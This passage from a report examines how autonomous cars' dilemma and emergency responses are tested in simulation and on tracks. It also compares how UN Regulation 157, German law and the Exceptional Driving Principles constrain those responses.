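In about two-thirds of the collisions, the approaching vehicle ran into the test car. Li and colleagues blame whichever vehicle's front end hits the other. That rule is doubtful here, because the test car was always merging, changing lanes or crossing at a yield sign, and should have given way.

The outcome could change within a very short distance. In one set of runs, the LGSVL car started from a standstill at a yield sign:

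| Distance of the approaching vehicle | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Up to 44.4 m | The test car lets it pass, but waits inside the junction |
| 45.0 m | The test car hits it |
| 45.6 m | It hits the test car |
| 46.3 to 50 m | The test car crosses first, but both are in the junction at once |
| 80 m or more | The test car crosses safely if there is room beyond the junction |

Both kinds of collision fall within a band less than 2 metres wide. A tester who used only the 40-metre steps would have tried 40 and 80 metres and seen no collision.

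More room did not always make a case easier. When Apollo approached a merge at 15 m/s, it generally went first if the other vehicle was 65 to 80 metres away, waited if it was 90 to 150 metres away, and went first again from 160 metres. The other vehicle, also running an autopilot, stopped and let Apollo in at the shorter distances, but at the middle distances it had time to shift sideways within its lane and drive past. Apollo's response therefore depended on how the two programs reacted to each other, which nobody could have worked out from either program's rules alone.

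This is a problem for the test method, which assumes that a car able to handle a hard case will also handle easier ones. If that were true, testers could check only the hardest cases. Li and colleagues call behaviour that breaks this assumption irrational, and say it makes a systematic search for defects extremely difficult.

A car's response can also depend on what it was doing just before the emergency. Apollo needs 50 metres to stop from 20 m/s, and covers the last 20.4 metres after slowing to 15 m/s. If it starts braking at 15 m/s, it needs 31.7 metres, because its braking builds up gradually from zero. A test that sets only the speed and distance could therefore give different results depending on whether the car was already braking.

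The LGSVL autopilot set off on a green light and began to stop when the light turned yellow, even when it no longer had room to stop before the junction. In all 53 traffic-light cases, it stopped inside the junction. Stopping on yellow is sensible, but the rule needed a check that the car could stop in time.

The researchers included only cases in which a safe response should have existed, so none of them was a dilemma. They also tested only vehicles, with no pedestrians, and gave each autopilot the exact positions of everything around it instead of making it rely on sensors.

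### How Autoware passed 6 of 14 scenarios

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, built a driving test from 14 common city situations, including some with pedestrians. They ran Autoware.Universe, the latest version of Autoware at the time, through 723 cases in a simulator. They chose the cases by how hard the car would have to brake to avoid a collision, compared with recordings of human drivers, which included 11,701 events of vehicles cutting in.

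The car ran each case three times. It failed a case if it collided in any run, and it failed a scenario if it failed any case in that scenario. Autoware passed 499 of the 723 cases, but only 6 of the 14 scenarios.

| Scenario | Cases passed |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian crosses at a crosswalk | 50 of 50 |
| Pedestrian crosses away from a crosswalk | 7 of 33 |
| Vehicle cuts in | 32 of 46 |
| Oncoming vehicle drifts into the car's lane | 0 of 51 |
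| Vehicle merges into a roundabout ahead of the car | 19 of 74 |

The results differed markedly between the two pedestrian scenarios. Liu and colleagues report that the software recognised that a pedestrian meant to cross only when there was a crosswalk. Uber's software in Tempe had a similar limitation seven years earlier.

Late or weak braking caused other failures. In one case, a pedestrian was 14.7 metres away when the scene began, which should have been easy to handle. The car didn't brake until it was very close, and then never braked harder than 2.5 m/s². In another, a vehicle turned left across the car's path. The car reacted within a second, but braked at no more than 3 m/s² when it needed more than 4.3 m/s². A comfort limit could have caused the weak braking, but the published results do not show whether one did.

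The team also drove the car around a simulated town about 3,500 times. To save time, they made other drivers behave dangerously more often than real drivers do, then corrected for this when they counted crashes. For example, if the simulator makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times more common, each crash caused by that manoeuvre counts as a thousandth of a crash. They estimated that Autoware would crash about once every 330 miles, compared with once every 330,000 miles for a human driver. Autoware is a research platform, so this estimate is weak evidence about commercial robotaxis.

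The long drives exposed problems that the fixed scenarios had missed. At one small roundabout, the car moved aside for a merging vehicle and then got stuck, but only when the two vehicles were in a particular position relative to each other. The team reported the bug and Autoware's developers fixed it. The car also tended to rely on its right of way in roundabouts and react to an aggressive driver only once that driver had entered its path, so it crashed several times.

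This study doesn't cover dilemmas either. The researchers left out cases that required harder braking than any human in their data had managed. That is fair in a test of competence, since a car should not fail for hitting something it could not avoid. But a tester would need to run those cases to find out how the car responds when a collision is unavoidable.

### How much harm each road user bears

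Counting collisions doesn't show who gets hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with two others in 2,000 simulated scenarios, many of them deliberately dangerous. The others were a standard planner that ignored risk and a self-protective planner that minimised only the risk to its own car.

*An Ethical and Risk-aware Framework for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, 2024) repeated the comparison with weights from an online survey of 247 people, most of them men in their twenties. The harm to each party in a collision was scored from 0 to 1, and the table gives the totals. Pedestrians and cyclists are also included in the column for other road users.

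| Planner | Own car | Other road users | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 12.30 | 16.38 | 7.75 | 28.68 |
| Self-protective | 8.97 | 6.57 | 3.41 | 15.54 |
| Combined ethical principles | 9.48 | 5.73 | 1.50 | 15.21 |
| Worst-case harm only | 16.26 | 11.65 | 5.10 | 27.91 |

Compared with the self-protective planner, the ethical planner reduced harm to pedestrians and cyclists by 56% and increased harm to its own car by 6%. Total harm hardly changed, so the ethical planner mainly moved harm from one group to another. Most of the improvement over the standard planner came from taking risk into account at all, even if only the risk to the car itself.

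The planner in the last row minimises the greatest harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely. In the simulation, pedestrians fared worse with it than with the self-protective planner. This is the most surprising result in the table, because the principle sounds like a rule for protecting pedestrians.

These totals depend on a small number of collisions, so the exact differences are uncertain. In the original paper, which weighted the principles equally, the ethical and self-protective planners caused similar harm to other road users.

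Geisslinger also found that the planners' paths hardly differed in most scenarios, and the effect became visible only across all 2,000 scenarios. A reviewer who watched a few videos of each planner would probably not have noticed it. In some scenarios, however, the paths favoured under different principles were more than 10 metres apart after two seconds, and these scenarios are worth examining one by one.

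In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) argue that risk also depends on what each person can see and predict. A driver who has the automated car in a blind spot cannot prepare for it to cut in, so the manoeuvre is riskier for that driver than the car calculates. Their planner estimates risk from each road user's point of view. They tested it in 683 scenarios against a version that considered only the car's own risk. Balancing everyone's risk raised the car's own by 7.5% to 8.7% and lowered the risk to every other road user by 8.4% to 22.3%, depending on how predictable the car was to them.

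A third version, which accounted only for other people's risk, had the highest overall risk. It put its own car in much more danger but did not consistently make others safer than the balanced version did.

Tolksdorf and colleagues criticise the Munich planner for assuming that risk is the same from every side, which is only partly fair. The planner's harm formula includes both vehicles' masses and treats pedestrians separately from people in cars, so it rates a collision as worse for a cyclist than for a driver. But it leaves out how well the cyclist can predict the car's movements.

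The percentages in the 2026 study are also weaker evidence than a count of injuries. They measure the quantity the planner was designed to minimise, and the researchers set by hand how uncertain other road users were about the car.

### A plan for 6,000 runs

A tester could adapt these methods to find a car's dilemma response. Suppose the car approaches a person in its lane at five speeds, and the person appears at ten distances. The person is an adult, a child or a cyclist. A second adult stands in one of two positions, either well away from the road or in the lane the car would use to swerve. This makes

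5 × 10 × 3 × 2 = 300 scenes

and 20 repeats of each make 6,000 runs. At ten seconds a run, one computer working in real time would finish in about 17 hours.

The results form six maps, one for each combination of person and bystander position, with speed on one axis and distance on the other. For example, suppose the constructed car has no comfort limit, the next lane is empty, and the distances go from 5 to 50 metres in steps of 5. The car brakes if it can stop in time, swerves if only swerving would avoid the person, and otherwise brakes and hits the person.

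| Speed | Hits the person at | Swerves at | Stops at |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 5–10 m | Never | 15–50 m |
| 12.5 m/s (45 km/h) | 5–10 m | Never | 15–50 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 5–15 m | 20 m | 25–50 m |
| 17.5 m/s (63 km/h) | 5–20 m | 25 m | 30–50 m |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 5–20 m | 25–30 m | 35–50 m |

When the second adult is in the next lane, the car's lane penalty keeps it in its own lane. In the four scenes where it would otherwise have swerved, it brakes instead and hits the person ahead at 10 to 42 km/h. It would be alarming if a real car's maps were the same whether or not the next lane was occupied, because the car would be swerving without regard to who was there.

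The most informative parts of a map are the boundaries where the response changes, because one rule stops applying there or another takes over. The tester can look for that rule and ask whether anyone intended the change to happen at that point. Runs within a region all give the tester much the same information.

Some boundaries come from physics. If a person appears just inside the constructed car's stopping distance, the car still loses most of its speed before hitting them. With Uber's software in Tempe, the impact speed would have jumped from zero to nearly full speed. A jump like that suggests that a rule has switched the braking off, and a tester who records impact speeds as well as collisions could spot it without seeing any code.

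Steps of 5 metres are too coarse to locate a boundary precisely, so the tester should halve the gap wherever the response changes. Three halvings narrow the gap to about 60 centimetres, similar to the finest steps in the LGSVL tests. The constructed car's six maps contain 39 boundaries, so narrowing them all would take another 2,340 runs.

Halving only narrows down boundaries that the first grid has revealed. If the car stops at 30 and 35 metres but behaves strangely at 32, the tester will never look there. Testing some randomly chosen distances as well would help. If the strange behaviour covers 2% of the range, 150 random distances have about a 95% chance of hitting it at least once.

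The maps can show that a car treats a child differently from an adult, but the tester would still need to swap the child's and adult's positions to find out why.

### What 20 repeats can rule out

Suppose the car never swerves into the bystander in 20 runs of a scene. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no such swerve is (1 − p)²⁰. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

so the car could still swerve into the bystander about 14% of the time, at the usual 95% level of confidence. To bring the limit down to 1%, the tester would need about 300 clean runs of that scene. For 0.1%, it would take about 3,000.

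Three runs, as in the Autoware test, rule out much less, because a car that fails half the time will still pass all three one time in eight. Liu and colleagues partly make up for this by running many similar cases. At crosswalks, for instance, Autoware completed 150 runs without a collision.

Pooling all 6,000 runs would lower the limit to about 0.05%, but that limit applies to the average over 300 scenes. A single scene with a rate of 14% would raise the average by only 0.05 percentage points. A company could therefore truthfully report a tiny overall rate for a car that hits a bystander in one run out of seven in one of the scenes.

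A widespread fault can also be missing from many parts of the map. If the car had a 5% chance of swerving wrongly in each run of every scene, about 108 of the 300 scenes would show no wrong swerves. The tester should therefore look at neighbouring scenes together before concluding that a blank area is safe.

All these figures assume that the runs can turn out differently, but Li and colleagues had to make their autopilots behave repeatably. They changed the order in which Autoware's modules ran, switched off an option that let Apollo run tasks in parallel, and fixed the random settings of the other two autopilots. This makes a fault easier to reproduce but hides any response that depends on which module finishes first. A tester could use fixed settings to investigate faults and leave the normal variation in place when measuring how often faults occur.

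### Where simulation misleads

If a simulator gives the planner everyone's exact position, the map describes only the planner's response, not the whole car's. Simulating the camera and lidar data is better, but the results then depend on how realistic those data are. One partial solution is to measure the distances at which real sensors detect objects and delay detection in the simulation to match.

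Tyres are another source of error. Geisslinger modelled the car as a single moving point with limits on its acceleration and steering, and assumed that it followed every planned path exactly. This model is reasonable for comparing planners, but not for finding the last point at which a swerve works. If a wet road halved the constructed car's braking and sideways grip, its stopping distance from 20 m/s would grow from 35 metres to 63, while the distance it needs to swerve would grow from 24 metres to 31. The stretch where the car can still swerve in time but can't stop would become about three times as long. Li and colleagues found that some autopilots assumed unrealistically strong acceleration or braking, which can make critical situations look easier than they are.

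People are the hardest part to simulate. In both studies of risk distribution, the other road users followed fixed paths and never reacted to the car, which can make cautious driving look more dangerous than it is. When Geisslinger lowered the maximum risk that the planner would accept, total harm fell from 15.21 to 12.00, but lowering it further raised harm to 12.73. A likely reason is that the simulated drivers never braked, so they could hit the car from behind when it slowed down. Real drivers would usually brake, although not always in time.

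### What track tests add

Track tests use a car's real sensors, brakes and tyres together. Liu and colleagues tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving software version 12.5.5 at the University of Michigan's test track. A dummy car and a dummy child moved on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over safely. The team attached a GPS receiver to the Tesla to time the tests, and needed no access to its software. The Tesla passed all ten cases, five with a vehicle turning left across its path and five with a child crossing away from a crosswalk.

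These results are encouraging but limited. The car was travelling at 20 mph, and the team presented the tests as a demonstration of their method, not a full assessment. Ten passes are also consistent with a failure rate of up to 26% in similar cases.

At ten minutes each, including setup, 6,000 track tests would take 1,000 hours, so nobody is likely to run that many for every version of a car. Track tests are better used to check the boundaries found in simulation. If the simulated car can stop in time from 35 metres but the real one needs 40, the simulator is inaccurate, and the tester should correct it before trusting the rest of the map.

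A test track cannot show how people would react, because dummies follow a programmed path, and it cannot fully recreate a crowded street. For both, a company has to compare its simulations with recordings from ordinary driving and from the few real emergencies its cars encounter.

### Why a software update can redraw the map

A map is valid only for the software that produced it. If engineers changed just one number, restoring the constructed car's comfort limit of 2 m/s², the car would no longer swerve in any of the scenes in the table, and in four of them it would hit a person it had previously missed. The engineers might notice only smoother lane changes in their ordinary tests.

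Changes elsewhere in the software can have similar effects. A new detector may recognise cyclists sooner but children later, and with a new prediction model the planner may plan for a pedestrian to stop. A company should rerun the same scenes after each change and compare the maps cell by cell. Many differences will be improvements, but the company should investigate any that nobody expected, including those in which the number of collisions stays the same but the car hits a different person.

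Engineers can sometimes explain why a change to a rule-based controller should affect only part of the map. A lower steering limit, for example, should mainly affect scenes where the car used to swerve. Retraining a learned planner can change the response anywhere, even in situations that have little to do with the new training data, so engineers have to run the whole sweep again.

A learned planner's boundaries may also be less regular. Liu and colleagues warn that such systems can fail unpredictably, and in routine driving as well as in rare emergencies. The tester should therefore vary details that should not matter, such as the person's clothing or the angle of the sun, and test more random scenes between the grid points.

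Li and colleagues conclude that AI should be limited to perception, with conventional software making the driving decisions. Conventional software is easier to inspect when a test fails. But their tests bypassed perception, and much of the planning code in these autopilots is hand-written, so learned perception can hardly explain the results. Apollo's response to a merging gap was irregular despite the hand-written code, so a tester should not assume that a system will behave smoothly between two test points just because people wrote its rules.

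In a car that combines a network with a checking layer, testers should also record whether the network or the fallback produced each path. Retraining the network could change which emergencies the fallback handles without changing how the fallback itself behaves.

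## Fixing the emergency response in advance: UN Regulation 157, German law and the Exceptional Driving Principles

Engineers who have mapped how a car responds still need to know how it should respond. Three texts set this out in advance for emergencies in which a car cannot stop in time. UN Regulation 157 sets conditions for approving a type of lane-keeping system, and a German Act of 2021 covers driverless cars on German roads. The Exceptional Driving Principles, by authors from Ford and Stanford, are a proposal with no legal force. The three texts have much in common, but each leaves some dilemmas unresolved.

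### When a car may leave its lane

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to systems that keep a car in its lane at up to 130 km/h while a driver remains available to take over. These systems may operate only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

Under the regulation, an emergency begins when braking at less than 5 m/s² can no longer prevent a collision. The car must then brake, as hard as it can if necessary, and may also swerve. It must continue until the danger has passed or the driver switches the system off. Uber's software in Tempe, which waited a second and then slowed the car gently, would not have met these requirements.

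If the car crosses a lane marking to escape, it must meet four further conditions:

- The swerve is at least as safe as braking, both for the people in the car and for everyone else.
- It does not cause a collision with another vehicle or road user in the car's predicted path.
- It does not force a vehicle in the other lane to brake "unmanageably".
- The car's sensors cover the front, sides and rear well enough to judge the risk.

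For comfort, the regulation also says that in an ordinary lane change the system should aim for no more than 1 m/s² of sideways acceleration beyond what the road's curve produces. Its conditions for an emergency swerve include no such figure. This matters because at 1 m/s² the car in the constructed example would need 2 seconds, and 40 metres of road, to move 2 metres sideways.

The emergency rules make swerving optional, so a manufacturer could reuse its lane-change software in emergencies, including the comfort limit. The car would then hardly ever find a swerve that avoided the collision. However, a more general clause requires a car to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another. An approval authority would have to decide whether a car had broken that clause if only its comfort limit stopped it from swerving, and there seems little reason to accept the limit as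 an excuse.

In June 2026 a UN forum approved a broader set of rules, the first global ones for fully autonomous driving systems, as UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. A notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months, running into 2027, to object to the draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a related proposal to exempt lane-keeping systems already approved under the new rules from Regulation 157.

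### What the German Act puts first

Germany's 2021 Act was meant to move driverless cars from trials into regular service, according to the government's draft, the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes*. It requires every such car to have an accident-avoidance system. Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, summarises what that system must do:

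1. It must avoid and reduce harm.
2. If it cannot avoid harming one legal interest or another, it must take their importance into account and give human life the highest priority. A legal interest is something the law protects, such as life, health or property.
3. If every option endangers human life, it must not weigh people by their personal characteristics.

These requirements do not mention the number of people. This number is not obviously a personal characteristic, so the Act does not clearly require or forbid a car to hit one person instead of two. The German ethics commission, whose 2017 report was the basis for the Act, had allowed victims to be counted only to a limited extent.

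Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argues that the Act regulates dilemmas too little to serve as a model for other countries, and that the law, rather than companies or individuals, should settle these choices. Kirchmair also argues that the European Convention on Human Rights obliges states to protect life, which gives minimising harm a prominent place and might even justify offsetting lives.

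### A ranking of duties

D'Amato and colleagues start from American traffic law, which they treat as a social contract between road users. Each driver owes every other road user a duty of care, which roughly means driving as a reasonable person would. Their principles rank this duty first, avoiding harm second and following the traffic code third. A car may break the traffic code to prevent an imminent collision, but it may not resolve a conflict with one person by breaching its duty to another.

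American courts already excuse some breaches of the traffic code. Florida's necessity defence applies only if the danger is real and imminent, the driver has no reasonable alternative, and the harm avoided outweighs the harm caused. A Texas court found that a driver may prudently leave the lane to avoid a fallen branch or a stray cyclist. Florida's requirement to weigh harms could lead a car to compare victims. D'Amato and colleagues avoid this by counting every collision as harm, regardless of severity, and asking only whether the car would cause a new one.

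The Exceptional Driving Principles define three distances around the car so that software can apply their ranking. Within the largest, other road users may force the car to brake or steer uncomfortably. The next is the least distance that satisfies the duty of care, and the smallest marks a collision. If the planner cannot respect all three distances and the traffic code, it gives up comfort first. This would have kept the swerve available in the constructed example, because the comfort limit would no longer have applied in the emergency.

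When a collision is imminent, the planner looks for a path that meets the first of these descriptions, then the second, and so on:

1. The car avoids the collision, keeps its duty-of-care distance from everyone and obeys the traffic code.
2. It does the same, but may come closer to whoever or whatever it is about to hit.
3. It may also break the traffic code, as long as it can return to legal driving or reach a safe state by the end of the manoeuvre.
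4. It can no longer avoid the collision, so it uses the maximum braking and steering available to reduce the impact, while still keeping its distance from everyone else.

The Exceptional Driving Principles use the example of a pedestrian who steps out in front of a car on a two-lane road with a double yellow line. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car crosses the line, goes around the pedestrian and returns to its lane. If another vehicle is approaching, crossing would breach the car's duty to that vehicle's occupants. The car therefore stays in its lane, brakes as hard as it can, steers within the lane if that helps, and may hit the pedestrian. RSS also keeps the car out of the oncoming lane in this case, but doesn't clearly require full braking.

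The principles prohibit coming too close to a third person as well as hitting one, so the distance that developers choose for everyday driving could decide who gets hurt in an emergency. Suppose a car can avoid a pedestrian only by swerving to pass 0.8 metres from a cyclist waiting at the roadside. If the duty-of-care distance is half a metre, the car swerves and nobody gets hurt, but if it is a metre, the car has to stay in its lane and hit the pedestrian. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large a distance can remove evasive options, but they give no figures.

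One of their rules would have helped in San Francisco. If the sensors fail when a collision is imminent, the car must treat the hazard as still present, even if it can no longer locate it. Cruise's software did the opposite when it lost track of the woman under the car.

### Two people ahead and one beside the lane

In the constructed example with two people ahead and a third beside the lane, a car that brakes in a straight line hits the two at 35 km/h. If its planner can also brake while swerving, and the car accelerates sideways at 3 m/s² while braking at 6.3 m/s², it hits the third person at about 40 km/h.

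By the fatality figures Davnall cites, a pedestrian's risk of death is very roughly 1.5 times as high at 40 km/h as at 35 km/h. Swerving would therefore kill slightly fewer people on average, although a small error in the estimates could reverse that result.

Regulation 157 does not cover streets with pedestrians, but its conditions would rule out the swerve because swerving causes another collision. The Exceptional Driving Principles also rule it out, and both texts call for hard braking. The German Act could support either choice. Its duty to reduce harm favours swerving into one person, while the ethics commission's objection to offsetting victims favours staying in the lane.

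| The car cannot stop, and... | Regulation 157 (applied by analogy) | German Act | Exceptional Driving Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next lane is empty | May swerve if this is at least as safe as braking | Swerve, if this reduces harm | Swerve, even across a solid line |
| One person is in the next lane | Brake in lane | Open | Brake in lane |
| An empty parked car is in the next lane | Brake in lane | Hit the parked car | Brake in lane |
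| It can miss either of the two people ahead, but not both | Open | Open, but not by personal characteristics | Open |

The three sets of rules disagree most clearly about the parked car. The German Act puts human life above property, so the autonomous car should hit the parked car unless this would put its own passengers in comparable danger. Regulation 157 prohibits an evasive lane crossing that causes a collision with another vehicle, and makes no exception for an empty one. The Exceptional Driving Principles do not let a car cause a second collision to escape the first, and they disregard severity, so read literally, they require the car to hit two people rather than the parked car.

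D'Amato and colleagues ignore severity because a car that never causes a second collision does not have to estimate injuries and does not draw anyone new into the crash. This is a good reason when the car would hit another person, but a weak one when it would hit an empty parked car. The principles would be more convincing with an exception for property, although developers would then have to make sure their cars could recognise an empty vehicle.

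In the table's last row, the two people are far enough apart that the car can steer past either one but will then hit the other. Both are already in danger, so the rule against involving someone new does not settle the choice. The German Act rules out choosing by age or sex but gives no other criterion. If the planner scores the two paths equally, whom the car hits depends on the order in which the planner generated them, as it would without any of these texts.

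### Why legal wording is hard to turn into code

These comparisons treat outcomes as known, but a planner can only estimate them. Hölzer cites *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans* (2025), in which Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair describe a tension between current law and how driving systems choose their paths. They argue that testing a learning system for acceptable behaviour requires a precise definition of what is ethically acceptable, and Hölzer adds that nobody has yet found one.

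The second German requirement applies when harm is unavoidable, but a planner may never calculate that any particular harm is certain. Suppose one path has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a pedestrian, and the other will certainly wreck a parked lorry. If human life always comes first, the car should wreck the lorry. Few people would want that, but the Act does not set a probability below which the risk to life no longer takes priority, so an engineer has to choose one.

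"Unmanageable" braking in Regulation 157 needs a number too. Suppose a car in the next lane is 20 metres behind and 10 m/s faster, and its driver takes a second to react. The gap will have shrunk to 10 metres by then, so the driver has to brake at

10² / (2 × 10) = 5 m/s²

to avoid hitting a car that swerves in ahead and holds its speed. For ordinary lane changes, the regulation sets a limit of 3 m/s² on the braking that a car may impose on others. It sets none for emergencies. A developer who borrowed the ordinary limit would rule out this swerve, while one who thought that drivers could manage 6 m/s² would allow it. Both could say that their cars follow the regulation.

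The condition that a swerve be "at least as safe" is even harder to apply. Suppose braking will certainly break one person's leg, while swerving has a 95% chance of hurting nobody and a 5% chance of killing someone. To calculate which is safer, the planner needs a value for how bad a death is relative to a broken leg.

More precise rules would also have drawbacks. Regulation 157 requires a car travelling at up to 60 km/h to avoid a pedestrian who is in plain view, crosses at no more than 5 km/h and would be hit within 20 centimetres of the car's centreline. Engineers can test this easily, but they could also tune a car to pass the test without ensuring that it can avoid a running child. Above 60 km/h, the regulation requires only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". A sensible compromise might be to keep the broad duty in the law and make each manufacturer publish the numbers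 it used to interpret that duty.

### The case for braking by default

Given this uncertainty, Hölzer argues that a car should brake unless there is a good reason to do something else. A car that swerves has to predict how everyone nearby will react, including people its sensors have missed. If it leaves the road, it may roll over or hit something it did not detect. It cannot always count the people in front of it, so a rule to save the larger group could make it choose the wrong group. Davnall's argument about tyre grip also supports braking.

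Hölzer also finds support in the law. Regulation 157 puts strict conditions on swerving, and a system can hardly show that a swerve reduces harm, as the German Act requires, if it can't foresee the result. The second point is an inference, since the Act's three requirements do not mention braking or foreseeability. The inference is reasonable, but it also applies to braking, because a car that brakes has to predict what it will hit and how hard.

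Another argument is that swerving can be unfair. Most dilemmas on the road probably begin when somebody breaks a traffic rule, and a swerve can move the danger to someone who was obeying the rules. The philosopher Rob Lawlor similarly thinks a self-driving car should not swerve if this puts other people at risk, even if diverting the trolley is right in the original thought experiment. People need safe spaces, such as pavements, where they can rely on traffic not to come at them.

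Public opinion may be less hostile to this than the Moral Machine suggests. Players of that survey had to choose between victims, but a smaller study by Bigman and Gray also let people answer that the car should treat both sides equally. With that option, the share who preferred to save people of higher social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%. In a book on dilemmas, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% still wanted to save the larger number. Hölzer checked the study's supplementary data and thinks Paulo and Kirchmair reversed the figures, and that 81.6% chose equal treatment while only 17.9% wanted to save more lives. If so, the book loses much of its evidence for saving the larger group. But people who prefer equal treatment do not necessarily prefer braking, because a car could also treat people equally by choosing at random.

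Hölzer works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz and wrote the article as a doctoral candidate at Hamburg University of Technology. Hölzer discloses this in the article and states that the views are personal. Kirchmair notes that Mercedes-Benz received one of the first approvals under Regulation 157. A braking default would presumably be easier for a carmaker to build, test and defend in court than a rule for choosing between victims. The carmaker's interest is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

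### What a fixed default leaves out

A car that brakes in a straight line can hit more people than one that swerves. With two people ahead and one to the side, the planner's estimates of expected deaths are too close to justify a swerve. With ten people ahead and the same speeds, braking would cause about six times as many expected deaths as swerving. The estimates would have to be badly wrong for braking to be the safer choice, so uncertainty alone is no longer a good reason to brake. Someone who still thinks the car should stay in its lane has to appeal to the rights of the person to the side.

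That would be a moral argument, and a fixed default is a moral choice whether or not anyone defends it as one. In every car that runs the software, it favours people outside the car's lane over those in it. Paulo and Kirchmair describe holding course as a decision to let "fate" take over. That description makes some sense for a driver who freezes, but an engineer who writes the default months earlier, after seeing simulations of whom it will hit, leaves much less to fate.

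Braking can also endanger the people behind. Regulation 157 requires the car to consider whether a swerve would force someone in the next lane to brake too hard, but its rules on emergency braking contain no matching test for the vehicle behind. Drivers are supposed to leave enough room to stop, which is a fair reason for the difference. But a motorcyclist behind the car may have to stop just as suddenly, and a lorry close behind the motorcyclist might not stop in time.

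In some places, a car that only ever brakes might not meet the standard expected of a human driver. D'Amato and colleagues cite California's jury instructions, under which ordinary care includes swerving when that is a reasonable way to avoid a collision. Hölzer proposes a default rather than an absolute rule, so the car could still swerve into a lane known to be empty. But the article does not specify how likely it must be that the lane is empty, and that threshold could affect more people than the choice of default. If it were 99.9%, the car might almost never swerve, and if it were 90%, the car might swerve into someone one time in ten when the probability only just met the threshold.

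### Learning the choice from human preferences

In all of these proposals, the rule comes first and the car is built to follow it. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (August 2026) instead trained a network on people's judgements, using reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method also used to train chatbots. People compare pairs of outcomes, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the network learns to choose actions that the reward model scores highly.

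When braking cannot prevent a collision, the network takes over and either holds the car's course, swerves left or swerves right. Mbrice and colleagues wrote 200 scenarios and used a fixed set of rules to determine which action would hit the fewest pedestrians. It was swerving left in 100 scenarios, holding course in 60 and swerving right in 40. Two people from a college population, neither trained in ethical theory, supplied the preferences.

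After training with these preferences, the network chose the action that hit the fewest pedestrians in 42.5% of test scenarios. A program that always swerved left would have been right in half of the full set of scenarios. Without the human feedback, the network's accuracy peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and disliked redirecting harm, and that the network accurately learned these preferences.

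Their results do not fit that explanation very well. The trained network never swerved left, but it did swerve right, and a dislike of redirecting harm should have discouraged both. During training, the reward model's scores levelled off while the network's real performance kept falling. Mbrice and colleagues attribute this to noise in the preferences. The simplest explanation is that two raters supplied too little data. The accuracy figures may also not be comparable. The test had 40 scenarios, so 42.5% is 17 correct answers, but no whole number of correct answers out of 40 gives 90.3%.

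They also trained a version meant to follow Kant's ethics, for which the right answer was always to hold course. It learned this reliably, which shows only that the training software worked.

Mbrice and colleagues acknowledge that two raters cannot represent the public, and a larger group would give a steadier signal. But the network would still be unable to brake, even to soften an impact, because the researchers removed braking from its options. The raters were never asked about braking, the response that Regulation 157 and the Exceptional Driving Principles both require.

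## Writing the response down: what a safety record should contain

Laws and default rules concern how a car should respond to a dilemma, but outsiders depend on what a developer records and discloses to learn how its car actually responds. American regulators have been asking for this information since 2016, and for the most part it is still only a request.

### Ten years of requests in the United States

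NHTSA's 2016 *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* warns in its item on ethics that a car's programming may establish an "implicit or inherent decision rule with significant ethical consequences", even when nobody intends an ethical rule. NHTSA wanted companies to make such decisions "consciously and intentionally" and to develop the algorithms openly, with advice from regulators, drivers, passengers and vulnerable road users. The item on system safety asked companies to keep every design choice, change and test traceable.

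A company that did all this would have had a good record of how its cars respond to dilemmas, but none of it was compulsory. NHTSA (2017) asked companies for voluntary letters on how they had addressed 15 safety areas. The agency then replaced the policy with *A Vision for Safety*, whose stated aims include encouraging new entrants and supporting innovation.

NHTSA had published three versions of its policy by the time the NTSB reported on the Tempe crash in 2019. The NTSB found that this guidance gave no way to evaluate a driving system, and recommended that NHTSA require safety self-assessments and evaluate them. NHTSA's *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) invited comments on how the agency might define and assess safety. The NTSB's reply, *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), still called for a requirement to make safety-critical information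 available and have it evaluated.

In March 2026, the law firm Sidley Austin noted in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* that the United States still had no federal regulation of driving systems comparable to the EU's. Companies must report certain crashes to NHTSA, but a crash report reveals a bad response only after it has happened.

NHTSA now plans a binding rule. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, said in July 2026 that it would first seek comments on the "behavioral competencies" a driving system needs and on tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends. Morrison wants objective standards so that manufacturers can know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply.

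That approach suits behaviour with an agreed right answer, such as stopping for a school bus. It is harder to apply to dilemmas, because people disagree about what should count as a pass. Regulators could still test part of the response, for example by setting a minimum braking rate and a maximum delay for a car with a person in its path, even if it cannot stop in time. Such a test would not settle whom a car should hit in a dilemma, but Uber's 2018 software would almost certainly have failed it.

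### What a safety case must cover in 2026

Several newer rules and bills are built around a safety case, a structured written argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. California's DMV finalised its version on 28 April 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). Under the DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company that wants to offer driverless rides or sell driverless cars to the public must submit a comprehensive description of its safety case, and an updated description when it applies to change the conditions its permit covers. The DMV may consult outside experts about the safety case.

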